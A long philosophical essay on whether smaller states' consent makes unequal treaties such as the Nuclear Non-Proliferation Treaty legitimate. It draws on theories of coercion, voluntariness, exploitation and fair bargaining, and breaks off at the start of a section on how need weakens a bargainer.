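# Does the Consent of Smaller States Make an Unequal Treaty Legitimate?

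## What an unequal treaty is and what consent is supposed to do

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (in the place of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. It must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, check that its civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In return, it gets a claim to share in civilian nuclear technology. No article explicitly grants the five nuclear-weapon states a right to their arsenals, but the treaty leaves those arsenals in place and does not require the five to admit inspectors. Article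 VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Nations, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons NPT 2026* (2026), counts 191 parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) also lists 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The best-known states outside the treaty are Israel, India and Pakistan, as Bottollier-Depois noted in *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars* (2026).

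People who defend this arrangement point out that each government joined by its own act and was not outvoted by a majority. Steven Miller opens his essay in *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, with the legal scholar Michael Glennon's point that international law cannot impose a rule on a state without that state's agreement. Defenders conclude that a state that accepted the terms has no more reason to complain than a buyer who agreed to a price.

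Critics reply that many states agreed under pressure, or because nothing better was on offer. Miller's essay collects several versions of the grievance. A Brazilian expert describes great powers using international norms "to impose their will on weaker nations". Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, says its member states have a legitimate grievance about their unequal obligations. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, calls the division between nuclear haves and have-nots a double standard. The Brazilian expert objects to the power behind the rules, Dhanapala to how the duties are distributed, and ElBaradei to having two classes of states at all, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

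Lawyers have long used the term "unequal treaty" for a treaty whose rights and duties fall very unevenly on its parties. They applied it mainly to the treaties that stronger powers imposed on China, Japan and Siam in the nineteenth century. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also divides its parties into two classes with different rights. A similar argument about unequal terms has begun over AI compacts, possible treaties that would limit who may develop advanced AI or own the chips it needs.

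### How a state consents

Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. A government's representative first signs the text. As the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, signing a treaty that requires ratification does not yet commit the state to the treaty's rules. It shows that the state is willing to proceed, and it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The second step is ratification. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, describes it as the act by which a state "establishes on the international plane its consent to be bound". The gap between the steps gives parliaments time to approve or reject the treaty, and it can be long. Egypt signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it in February 1981.

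A state that did not sign a treaty in time can accede to it, which has the same legal effect as ratifying. Only 93 of the NPT's 191 parties signed it. The other 98 accepted the existing text by accession or, for some new states, by succeeding to a treaty that an earlier state had joined. A joining state may sometimes exclude particular rules by entering a reservation, but the Vienna Convention prohibits reservations that contradict a treaty's object and purpose, so no state could join the NPT while reserving a right to build a bomb.

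These procedures rest on the principle of sovereign equality, which holds that states have the same legal standing however much they differ in size and strength, and that none has authority over another. The American chief justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "Russia and Geneva have equal rights". No state can therefore legislate for another, so new rules need agreement. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, traces the classic statement of this idea to a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, which held that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will". This was never entirely true, and Pavel lists as exceptions customary law, decisions of the UN Security Council, and a small set of rules, such as the ban on aggression, from which no state may opt out. But states still ordinarily take on treaty obligations by consenting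 to them.

The second function of consent is to protect states. If a state is bound only by the rules it accepts, powerful states cannot simply impose theirs, and each government remains the judge of what serves its own citizens. Pavel quotes Besson's *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), which presents the consent rule as a means for small and weak states to resist domination by large ones. Lister (2011) gives consent a third function, arguing from a version of John Locke's social contract that actual agreement makes much of international law legitimate.

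Pavel doubts that requiring consent protects weaker states as intended, because the same rule leaves strong states free to refuse. Under the NPT, for example, no one can bind the five nuclear-weapon states to a disarmament timetable they have not accepted. Sovereign equality also gives every state the legal power to refuse a treaty but does not change the consequences of refusing, so the power is of little use to a government that could not withstand them.

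### Three ways for a treaty to be unequal

Some international lawyers think "unequal treaty" is a useless category. Craven (2005), in *What Happened to Unequal Treaties*, sets out their reasoning before criticising it. They argue that every treaty is unequal in some respect, either in its benefits and burdens or in the strength of the states that made it. There is no standard for how much inequality is too much, and if courts tried to find one, every treaty would be open to challenge. A strict demand for balance would also forbid concessions that favour the weaker side. These are fair objections to using a single vague word as a legal test, but they have less force once the different meanings of "unequal" are separated.

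Whether a treaty's terms are unequal depends on what its text requires of each party. Article III of the NPT, for example, requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. A reader can see this inequality in the text without knowing how the states came to agree. The inequality is not necessarily objectionable, because uneven duties may reflect different circumstances or be offset by a benefit elsewhere in the bargain.

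Unequal bargaining power comes from differences in what each side could do if the talks failed. The World Trade Organization illustrates this better than the NPT. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, observe that a state must belong to the WTO to take part effectively in the world economy, and that membership means accepting a large number of intrusive rules. Bargaining power would be unequal even if every rule were the same for every member, because a small exporting state can't consider staying out the way a state with a huge home market can.

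Parties to a treaty have unequal status when they differ in their power to make decisions, their power to veto them, or the class they belong to. Under Article VIII of the NPT, an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. A state can lose its Board seat, and with it the veto over later amendments, but the five keep their veto permanently. The treaty also fixes who belongs to the favoured class, because only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. France and China qualified even though they did not join until 1992. India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, and would have to disarm to do so.

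Craven also reports the reply from defenders of treaty law, which is that ratification puts the parties on the same footing, whatever the balance of power during the talks. The treaty binds all of them, and all must perform it in good faith and answer for breaches. Craven worries that this equality can disguise a concession extracted by strength as a bargain between equals. In a two-tier treaty such as the NPT, Mexico and the United States are equally bound but have different obligations, so their equal standing under the treaty does not remove the inequality in its terms.

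### Binding in law, legitimate, and believed to be legitimate

A treaty is legally valid if it binds under international law. Lawyers judge this by looking at procedure and at a short list of defects. For example, a treaty obtained through the unlawful use of force is void. Harsh terms alone do not normally make a treaty invalid.

An arrangement is legitimate if the way it was made gives its subjects a moral duty to comply, whatever its content. Buchanan and Keohane use the example of a club. If I have agreed to follow the club's rules, I have a reason to follow a particular rule even when I think it pointless. They call this a content-independent reason. Now suppose that a government in the NPT concludes that a small arsenal would deter its neighbour and that inspectors would never find it. If the state complied only because doing so made it safer and saved money, it no longer has those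 reasons. If the treaty is legitimate, the state still has a reason to comply, because it undertook the obligation in a way that creates duties.

Philosophers disagree about how strong such a reason has to be. Buchanan and Keohane require less of international institutions than of states, only moral reasons to comply or at least not to obstruct. Some writers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* hold that a legitimate authority creates duties only when further conditions are met. The consent-based defence of the NPT needs a reason strong enough to be a duty, because it is meant to show that non-nuclear-weapon states have a duty to comply and no standing to complain.

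Legitimacy also differs from justice. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for keeping them apart. People disagree too much about justice to withhold support from every institution that falls short of it, and progress towards justice itself needs working institutions. So a critic who shows that the NPT distributes burdens unfairly has not yet shown that its parties may ignore it. Likewise, a defender who shows that the treaty is legal has not yet shown that it is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an institution is legitimate just because states created it by the proper legal procedure. One of their objections, which would apply even if all states were equally strong, is that many of the consenting governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so it is hard to see how their consent could confer a right to rule.

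A final question is whether people believe an arrangement is legitimate. This is a fact about opinion, and it matters in practice because an institution will have trouble getting its members to cooperate if they hold it in contempt. The evidence for the NPT is mixed. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the parties voiced general support for the treaty during four weeks of talks in New York but failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. Their support is probably real, but the reason for it is unclear. As Miller points out, states that joined without nuclear weapons must think that forgoing them is compatible with their interests. A government could praise the treaty on that ground alone while thinking the treaty's division of states into two classes is indefensible.

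### Power that nobody uses

Besson hoped that consent would guard weak states against domination. In political philosophy, to be dominated is to be subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses that power.

Suppose a small landlocked country's only railway to the sea crosses a large neighbour's territory. The neighbour can close the line at any time, for any reason, and no court or treaty prevents it. Its government is friendly and has never done so. Yet the small country's ministers decide not to raise a fishing dispute, choose their words carefully at the United Nations, and watch the neighbour's elections more anxiously than their own. The neighbour has neither interfered nor threatened to, but the small country still lives under domination because its use of the railway depends on the neighbour's goodwill. If the neighbour accepted an enforceable duty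 to keep the line open, its trains and geography would stay the same, but it would no longer have the power to interfere at will.

Coercion may be over once a treaty is signed, but domination can begin with the signature and last as long as the treaty does. A state might therefore accept, under no pressure, a treaty that leaves it at the mercy of others.

### Dividing the question

Whether the consent of smaller states makes an unequal treaty legitimate raises three questions. The first is whether the consent was valid, or whether threats or the lack of any acceptable alternative invalidated it. The second is whether valid consent ends domination, or whether a state can bind itself to an arrangement and still have a complaint about the power that others hold over it. The third is whether anything other than consent can justify unequal terms. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and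 Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, meaning by the good they do, even if they did not come out of agreement in free and fair conditions. If legitimacy is defined by how an arrangement was made, the good it does is a separate justification, but it could still give states a reason to comply.

Whether states freely consented to a treaty doesn't settle whether they should comply with it or whether its rules should change. If the NPT's non-nuclear parties consented under improper pressure, their consent doesn't justify the treaty, but perhaps they should still obey it because it prevents nuclear war. If they consented freely, they may owe compliance and still be right to demand a change in the rules.

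Different evidence bears on each question. Judging whether consent was valid requires a philosophical account of which pressures invalidate an agreement, the rules of treaty law, and facts about what states could have refused and what they would have lost by refusing. Negotiating records and studies of bargaining supply those facts. The conduct of states after joining bears mainly on domination, because it shows whether a party can still object or leave without ruinous loss. Draft AI compacts raise all three questions, especially the last when the case for a treaty rests on preventing a catastrophe. The number of ratifications, which defenders often cite, is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't show why states joined. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the NPT in the UN General Assembly in 1968, according to the voting record that the IAEA published with the text,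 and by 2002 all four had joined. They may have changed their minds about the treaty or found that staying outside it did them too much harm.

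## Philosophical arguments about consent given under pressure

Suppose Zambia joined the NPT because staying outside would have left it worse off. On one view, its promise is still binding because its government understood the terms and chose the better of two options. On the opposite view, a promise made to escape something worse has no more moral weight than handing a wallet to a robber. Philosophers were arguing about this by the seventeenth century, and one of their early examples was a ruler making peace.

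### Early arguments about forced promises

Thomas Hobbes (1651) argued in *Leviathan* that fear does not invalidate a promise. A prisoner who promises his enemy a ransom in return for his life must pay it, and a "weaker Prince" who makes "a disadvantageous peace with a stronger, for feare" must keep it. Hobbes saw a ransom agreement as an ordinary exchange of money for life. The prisoner could lawfully have handed over the money without promising anything, and Hobbes held that whatever a person may lawfully do, he may lawfully promise to do out of fear. Even a promise to a thief binds until the civil law cancels it, and there is no civil law above a prince that could cancel his promise.

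Hobbes allows exceptions to the duty to keep a promise made out of fear. A prince who has made peace may fight again if a new and just cause of fear arises. The cause must be new because a danger that did not stop him from promising cannot excuse him from keeping the promise. Nor can anyone promise not to resist an attack on his life. This second exception would not release a party to the NPT, because a state that gives up one class of weapon can still resist, but a neighbour's later acquisition of the bomb might count as a new cause of fear. Hobbes also held that a man should lay down his natural liberty only if others do the same, since he has no reason to disarm alone. A government could use that argument to refuse a two-tier treaty, but not to escape its obligations after signing.

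A century later Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), denied that force can create duties. To yield to force is "an act of necessity, not of will", or at most an act of prudence. A brigand with a pistol can make me surrender my purse, but if I could keep it from him, I would have no duty in conscience to hand it over. Hobbes could answer that the duty comes from the promise, not the pistol. Rousseau addresses this point when he discusses conquered peoples. A victor who spares them in return for obedience gives them nothing, because he had no right to kill them once they had laid down their arms. The state of war therefore continues despite the agreement.

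Hobbes and Rousseau disagree about what the stronger side had a right to do before the talks began. In Hobbes's state of nature everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies, so a victor who spares a life grants a benefit and may demand something in return. Rousseau thinks the victor merely refrains from a wrong. His premise is easier to accept among states that now recognise a ban on aggression. But his argument covers less than critics of unequal treaties need, because he was attacking slavery and total submission, where one side may demand everything and the other keeps nothing. A treaty that forbids one weapon and offers civilian technology in return is far less one-sided.

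Rousseau also argues that even if a man could sell his own freedom, he could not sell his children's, so an arbitrary government would need fresh acceptance in every generation to be legitimate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is permanent, and many people now living under it were born after their governments joined. A right to withdraw partly answers this objection, provided the country can bear the consequences of using it.

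In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume doubted that most people had ever consented to their governments. He rejected the contract theorists' claim that anyone who stays in a country tacitly accepts its ruler, because a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the labourer to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who does not freely accept the captain's authority by remaining aboard, since he would drown if he jumped.

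Hume's sleeping passenger resembles a new state bound by its predecessor's treaty, or an old party that stays in because withdrawal would ruin it, more than a state that negotiated, signed and ratified the treaty itself. The example therefore challenges the view that continued membership renews consent. Hume still called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but he thought it so rare that authority must usually have some other basis. *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law* (2023) makes the related argument that states have a duty to obey international law only if obeying it realises justice better than acting on their own judgment would, and that consent to treaties is valuable mainly as a way of producing law that meets this condition.

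### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his conditions, which apply easily to treaties. To get a small state to join a treaty, a strong state announces that staying out will bring a consequence that makes joining the more attractive choice. The small state believes this and joins, partly to avoid the consequence. If the small state refuses, the strong one has at most attempted coercion.

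These conditions need a further one, because ordinary trade also meets them. A shopkeeper also announces an unwelcome consequence of not paying, which is that the customer goes home without the goods. A company selling a drug that a patient will die without could say "your money or your life", just as a robber could. Nozick's answer was that a threat would leave its recipient worse off than a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events", while an offer would not. The test compares this baseline with whichever outcome the recipient likes less.

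Suppose a small state would do better overall by signing a treaty, which is worth 4 to it, than by refusing, which is worth 2. To tell whether the proposal is a threat or an offer, we compare the outcome the state likes less, refusing, with a baseline. If the state would have had 5 without any proposal, refusing leaves it 3 worse off, and the proposal is a threat. If it would have had 2 anyway, refusing leaves it no worse off, and the proposal is an offer. The case is harder if the state would have had 2 but had a right to 5. The proposal is then an offer on a predictive baseline, meaning what would probably have happened, but a threat on a moral baseline, meaning what ought to have happened.

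| What the state would have had | What it had a right to | Verdict on the predictive baseline | Verdict on the moral baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | threat | threat |
| 2 | 2 | offer | offer |
| 2 | 5 | offer | threat |
| 5 | 2 | threat | offer |

In every row the state does better by signing, since 4 is more than 2, so an observer who sees only the signature can't tell which row it came from. If the state would have had 3 without the proposal, signing leaves it one point better off and refusing leaves it one point worse off. Philosophers call this mixture of offer and threat a "throffer", and on this analysis it counts as a threat. A treaty's defender therefore can't rule out threats by proving that every party benefited.

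Nozick saw the problem of diverging baselines and illustrated it with a slave whose owner beats him every day. One day the owner proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer when judged by what usually happens, but few people would call it one, because the slave had a right not to be beaten. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the one without beatings.

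The rule works less well when the recipient has been getting more than it is owed. Suppose a rich state has sent its neighbour aid every year without owing it, and now makes next year's aid conditional on signing a treaty. The neighbour would prefer the baseline in which the aid continues, so by Nozick's rule the donor is making a threat. By the moral baseline, the donor is only declining to make another gift. Kiener's *Coercion* reports that critics have objected to giving the recipient's preference this role. Michael Gorr wanted preference to decide every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an electricity company would then be coercing customers when it cut them off for not paying, since they would prefer free electricity.

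David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, argued that an employer can coerce someone even while acting within his rights. He compared a proposal with what the recipient would have had if the proposer had not been holding it back. In his example, a destitute man on an island accepts a job at starvation wages. If the employer merely found him there, the job is an offer, though perhaps a shabby one. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats, the job is coercive. A great power that wrecks a regional pact and then presents its own treaty to the disappointed members resembles the employer who stops the boats. A related case is go-it-alone power, the ability of some states to create a regime without the others and so remove the situation the others preferred. If this lowers a small state's payoff from 5 to 2 before anyone makes it a proposal, whether the proposal counts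 as coercive depends on whether one measures from before or after the drop.

### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies mainly on the moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a proposal is coercive only if two conditions are met. The proposer must indicate that, if the recipient refuses, it will make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which usually means violating the recipient's rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice except to give in.

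The requirement that there be no reasonable choice keeps trivial threats from invalidating serious commitments, and whether it is met depends on what the proposer demands. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though he could still reasonably refuse to commit murder. The proposal is wrongful to the state that had a right to 5 and gets 2 if it refuses, but the numbers alone don't show whether refusal was reasonable. It was reasonable if 2 means somewhat more expensive reactor fuel, but perhaps not if 2 means losing the country's only protection against invasion.

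On a moralised account of coercion such as Wertheimer's, some threats are not coercive. Kiener compares a robber who demands money at gunpoint with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Philosophers who define coercion without moral terms say that both coerce, but on Wertheimer's account only the robber does. A defender of the NPT could use this distinction to justify sanctions against a state that refuses to renounce nuclear weapons. If no state has a right to acquire such weapons, sanctions that leave a state without them take nothing it was entitled to. Critics will answer that five states that keep their own arsenals are poorly placed to enforce this rule.

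Wertheimer's tests can't settle that exchange, because applying them requires first knowing what rights each state has. Some of his opponents complain that this is circular or gets the order of explanation backwards. But Kiener notes that those who leave morality out of the definition of coercion often admit a drawback too. They can say when one party has coerced another, but not directly when the coercion makes consent invalid, which is what matters for an argument about treaties.

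### Signing because nothing else is acceptable

Serena Olsaretti's *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) criticised Nozick's account of voluntary choice and its use in defending unregulated markets. Her own account drops the baseline and holds that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. What is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, so a guest who considers only champagne drinkable still drinks it voluntarily. Colburn's *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008) repeats two cases Olsaretti uses to separate voluntariness from freedom. Nobody stops Daisy from leaving her city, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily because the surrounding desert would kill her. Wendy stays in her city voluntarily because she likes it there, even though an impassable fence means she is not free to leave.

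On this view, whether the state in the numerical example signs voluntarily depends on whether 2 falls below a floor of acceptable well-being, and the 5 is irrelevant. If the floor is 3, a state that signs to avoid falling below it signs non-voluntarily, even if it would have had 2 anyway and nobody threatened it. If the floor is 1, it signs voluntarily, even though refusing would leave it three points below what it had a right to. So a state can be coerced by Nozick's test and still act voluntarily by Olsaretti's, or act non-voluntarily by Olsaretti's test without being coerced by Nozick's.

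Whether a government signs voluntarily also depends on its reason for signing. Two governments might face the same ruin outside a treaty, but one might sign to avoid it and the other because it wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Only the first signs non-voluntarily. Colburn adds that voluntariness depends on what the signer believes, even if the belief is false. A bank manager who opens the safe at gunpoint does so non-voluntarily even if, unknown to her, the gun is empty. By the same reasoning, a government that signs because it mistakenly fears sanctions also signs non-voluntarily.

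Colburn also proposes that an alternative should count as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing, or people whose welfare they treat as their own. Otherwise, someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby because they see no acceptable alternative would be acting involuntarily, which seems odd. Olsaretti, in her reply *The Concept of Voluntariness*, argues that the moral character of the options should also affect whether a choice is voluntary. Colburn's version seems preferable for a treaty against some catastrophe, since a government that joins because it believes staying out would be wrong has acted on its own judgment about as fully as a government can.

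According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a person who is substantively responsible for an outcome "cannot complain of the burdens or obligations that result". Defenders of the NPT make a similar claim about the states that joined without nuclear weapons. Olsaretti holds that people are responsible in this sense only for voluntary choices. If she is right, a state whose choice was not voluntary because it had no acceptable alternative may complain about its burdens even when no other state wronged it.

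A state's consent may be valid even if it had no acceptable alternative. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, compares two threats to the owner of a struggling nightclub. In one case, a customer says he will stop coming unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours unless he is let in. Either would cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in both times and acts just as voluntarily in each case, but only the threat of slander invalidates his consent. This is a good objection to using voluntariness as a test of whether an agreement binds. People with no acceptable options may still be owed help by somebody, even if not by the customer who stays away.

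### Pressure from circumstances and from third parties

Poverty or geography can push a state towards a treaty without anyone intending it. Kiener reports that almost all theorists reserve the word coercion for pressure exerted by people. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, gives a pair of cases that shows why. If a drug company sells you a medicine you need to stay alive, your agreement to pay is valid. If I steal the medicine after you have bought it and sell it back to you, your agreement is invalid, or at least badly flawed. Your need is equally great in both cases, but only in the second did you already have a right to the medicine. So need alone does not spoil consent, although Olsaretti holds that it can make the choice non-voluntary.

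Pressure can also come from a person who does not intend it. In one of Dougherty's cases, a man lets someone pinch him because he has accurate information that this person smashes the glasses of people who refuse. The pincher has made no threat and may not intend to influence anyone, but the consent is still invalid. A small state might sign a treaty for a similar reason if its large neighbour had a record of invading countries that refused. The neighbour would not have to make a threat, so a historian who found none in the archives could not conclude that the small state had signed without pressure.

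Consent given under pressure can still bind when the threat comes from a third party. Enoch imagines a man who hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened to beat him up. The thug's wrongful threat caused the contract, but the man still owes the bodyguard his fee. If the thug had demanded the money for himself, the man would owe him nothing. An unequal alliance can resemble the bodyguard's contract when a state threatened by a neighbour gives a distant protector bases or a voice in its foreign policy.

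Philosophers disagree about how to explain the difference. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that illegitimate threats from third parties invalidate consent if they are strong enough to control the choice, just as threats from the recipient do. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the consent is valid if the recipient has offered every option it had a duty to offer, and no option it had a duty to withhold because offering it would reduce the other's autonomy. Kiener, in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, also looks to the recipient's conduct, while Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, think the consent is only partly valid. Enoch proposes that people consent to one thing in preference to another, such as paying the bodyguard in preference to being beaten. The effect of the consent then depends on who was entitled to what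 beforehand. The man had a right against the thug not to be beaten, but he had no right to the bodyguard's services for free.

On both Gerver's and Enoch's accounts, the protector's case depends on whether it already owed the frightened state protection. If it did, it is demanding something in return for protection it should have given freely. Otherwise, it is in the same position as the bodyguard, even if its terms are harsh.

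The NPT differs from these two- and three-person cases because each party makes its promise to some 190 others, most of which were never in a position to threaten it. Suppose a great power bullied a small state into joining. If consent can be valid towards one recipient and invalid towards another, the small state might owe the great power nothing but still be bound by its promise to Mexico. Keeping that promise would mean forgoing nuclear weapons entirely, so the small state would still have to comply with the treaty. The great power would lose only its standing to complain of a breach.

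Enoch warns against stretching third-party coercion to cover every unjust background condition, because almost all agreements are made amid some injustice and so almost all would be invalid. The same is true of treaties. A critic who argues that colonial history or unequal wealth alone invalidates a small state's consent to the NPT has to explain why it does not also invalidate that state's consent to fishing agreements and postal conventions.

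### Exploitation that benefits both sides

A treaty can be unfair to a small state even if nobody coerced the state and the treaty leaves it no worse off. Exploitation here means taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from exploitation that benefits both sides. Locke gave an early example of the second kind, in which a seller unjustly charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100, because the captain has to pay it. The captain is better off buying the anchor at that price than going without one, but he still has a grievance.

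The small state that would have had 2 anyway and gets 4 by signing gains 2, and on either baseline nobody has threatened it. Suppose the great power gains 20 from the same treaty, and a slightly more generous text would have given the small state 8 and the great power 16. Suppose also that the great power held out for the less generous text because it knew the small state could not walk away. In *Exploatering och social underordning*, Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) show how hard it is to say what is wrong with such bargains. In their example, a person who urgently needs work takes a demanding job in a clothing factory, and the wrong is hard to identify because the employer has helped her more than anyone who offered her nothing.

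One answer is that the gains are divided unfairly. Locke could measure unfairness against the market price, and he thought a merchant might charge more for corn in a town close to famine as long as that was the going rate there. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons have no going rate, so the standard for a fair division has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from an account of fair bargaining conditions. In *Exploitation*, Allen Wood (1995) argues instead that to exploit people is to use them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which we think is shameful to do and degrading to suffer, although it is not unjust by definition. On that view, a government might resent how a great power treated it during the talks even if the final terms were tolerable.

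Some philosophers would still call the great power's conduct coercion. Joan McGregor argues that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker depends on it, if it can influence whether the weaker suffers some grave harm, and if it takes advantage of both facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that part of this dispute is verbal, and that it is clearer to say that superior bargaining strength tends to produce exploitation and that people sometimes use coercion to get or keep that strength. The distinction matters in practice because someone who has coerced a state should release it from the agreement, whereas the natural remedy for exploitation is better terms. The captain needs the anchor and should pay something for it, and a small state that gains from an unfair treaty will usually prefer amending it to abolishing it.

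### The case for letting pressured consent stand

Defenders of pressured consent can argue, without relying on Hobbes's state of nature, that the weak benefit when their promises are binding. If nobody can rely on promises made from weakness, nobody will give anything in return for them, and the weak lose deals they need. A captor who knows that ransom promises are worthless has no reason to let a prisoner go home to collect the money. In the numerical example, a great power that cannot count on the small state's signature will not provide the benefits that made signing worth 4, and the small state is left with 2. A weak state may have little to offer besides its word, since it lacks a strong state's fleets and markets.

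The other half of the argument is about respect. We refuse to enforce contracts against children because we think they cannot judge them, and John Stuart Mill called freedom of contract in their case "but another word for freedom of coercion". A critic who sets aside a small state's ratification seems to treat its government like a child, though its ministers may have studied the text, judged that isolation would be worse than a bad treaty, and chosen well. Enoch notes that a man who pays off a thug may still be proud of having handled the danger sensibly, which would make no sense if he had not really acted.

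The argument about lost deals holds for offers but mostly fails for threats. If the small state would have had 5 without the proposal, the great power's threat is profitable only because the signature binds. If such signatures did not bind, the great power would have less reason to threaten, and the small state would have a better chance of keeping its 5. A war already under way is a harder case. If a peace made in fear binds nobody, the winning side has a reason to fight on until the loser has nothing left to promise, so the weaker prince may be the one who most wants his promise to bind. But this is only an instrumental reason to keep the peace, because it stops the killing, and does not show that the prince accepted the terms in a way that removes his complaint.

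Critics can say that finding that a great power made a wrongful threat does not insult the government that gave in, because the fault lies in what the stronger party did. The nightclub owner was equally competent whether the customer threatened slander or threatened to stay away. The charge of paternalism is more serious against someone who would cancel a treaty solely because a state was desperate, since an outsider must then declare that the state's options were too poor for its choice to count.

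Letting the pressured state decide for itself whether to keep the agreement respects its judgment, but a partner that knows the state may cancel later cannot rely on its promise and will offer less for it. Probably no rule gives weak states both full freedom to commit themselves and full freedom to withdraw. The sensible course is to let states that are desperate but not threatened bind themselves, and to refuse the stronger party any benefit from its own wrongful threats.

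Even then, the defence of pressured consent gives a state good reasons to keep its word, but no reason to stop complaining. Enoch points out that consent can have effects short of full permission, such as making a wrong less serious or changing how much compensation someone owes.

### What a definition cannot supply

Philosophers can stipulate the facts of their examples, such as that the gun was loaded and that the victim gave in only for that reason. For a real treaty, somebody has to find out what the state would have had without it, what it believed would follow a refusal, and why it signed. The people who act for a state may also have different reasons. If the foreign minister signed to please an ally and the parliament ratified to save money, Olsaretti's test, which depends on the reason for a choice, gives no obvious answer.

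Facts alone would not be enough either. The Carnegie Council's *International Trade* (2006) uses the example of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Two people might agree completely about its likely effects and still disagree about whether it is just, because one cares more about poor people's access to medicines and the other about inventors' rights. In practice it is often hard to tell whether people disagree about the facts or about justice. After the trade talks in Hong Kong, a spokesman for the charity Oxfam said that rich countries' interests had "prevailed yet again", while the head of the WTO called the organization a "healthy and democratic common institution". They may have disagreed about what happened in the negotiations, or about what poor countries had a right to expect there.

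Whether pressure to join a treaty counts as a threat or an offer depends on how a state would have fared without the treaty, and this baseline is especially hard to establish for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). If nobody had proposed the NPT, a small state might have kept its nuclear option while its neighbours stayed much the same, leaving it better off than under the treaty. In that case, the pressure to join looks like a threat. But several of those neighbours might have built bombs, leaving the state worse off than under the treaty, and then the pressure looks like an offer of rescue. Nobody can observe either outcome, so the best available evidence is what governments at the time expected to happen and what they told each other while the text could still be changed.

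## Arguments that state consent needs fair bargaining

After the World Trade Organization was founded, many critics complained that rich countries had bargained too hard with poor ones, and that this damaged the organisation's legitimacy even though every member had agreed to join. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano examines what could justify that complaint. He keeps state consent at the centre of international law but adds conditions. States must represent their people, experts who help write rules must pursue aims that states have set, negotiations must be fair, and a state with a duty to cooperate may not refuse for bad reasons.

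### Why start with states

Christiano believes that everyone's interests count equally, wherever they live, and that people should have an equal say in the rules that govern them. These principles support requiring state consent, though they might seem to favour a world parliament, because states are still by far the most important means of making large-scale power answer to ordinary people. International organisations answer to the public only through states, and campaigning groups can help but do not make the decisions. If a treaty binds a country only once its government has agreed, its citizens have some say in the treaty's terms.

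He rejects majority voting. With one vote per state, a citizen of a tiny country would have far more power than a citizen of a large one. If China and Vietnam instead made treaties by a majority of their combined populations, the Chinese could impose laws that did not fit Vietnam's legal and political system. A consent rule lets each society work out how a new commitment fits with the ones it already has at home.

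If consent matters because it gives people a voice, a signature matters less when their government had no real influence over the terms. Christiano accepts that coercion and fraud invalidate consent, but he points out that an agreement free of both can still involve "the most appalling unfair advantage taking". Courts in many countries already require more than the absence of coercion and fraud. In common-law systems, for example, a judge can refuse to enforce a contract whose terms are unconscionable.

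### How need weakens a bargainer

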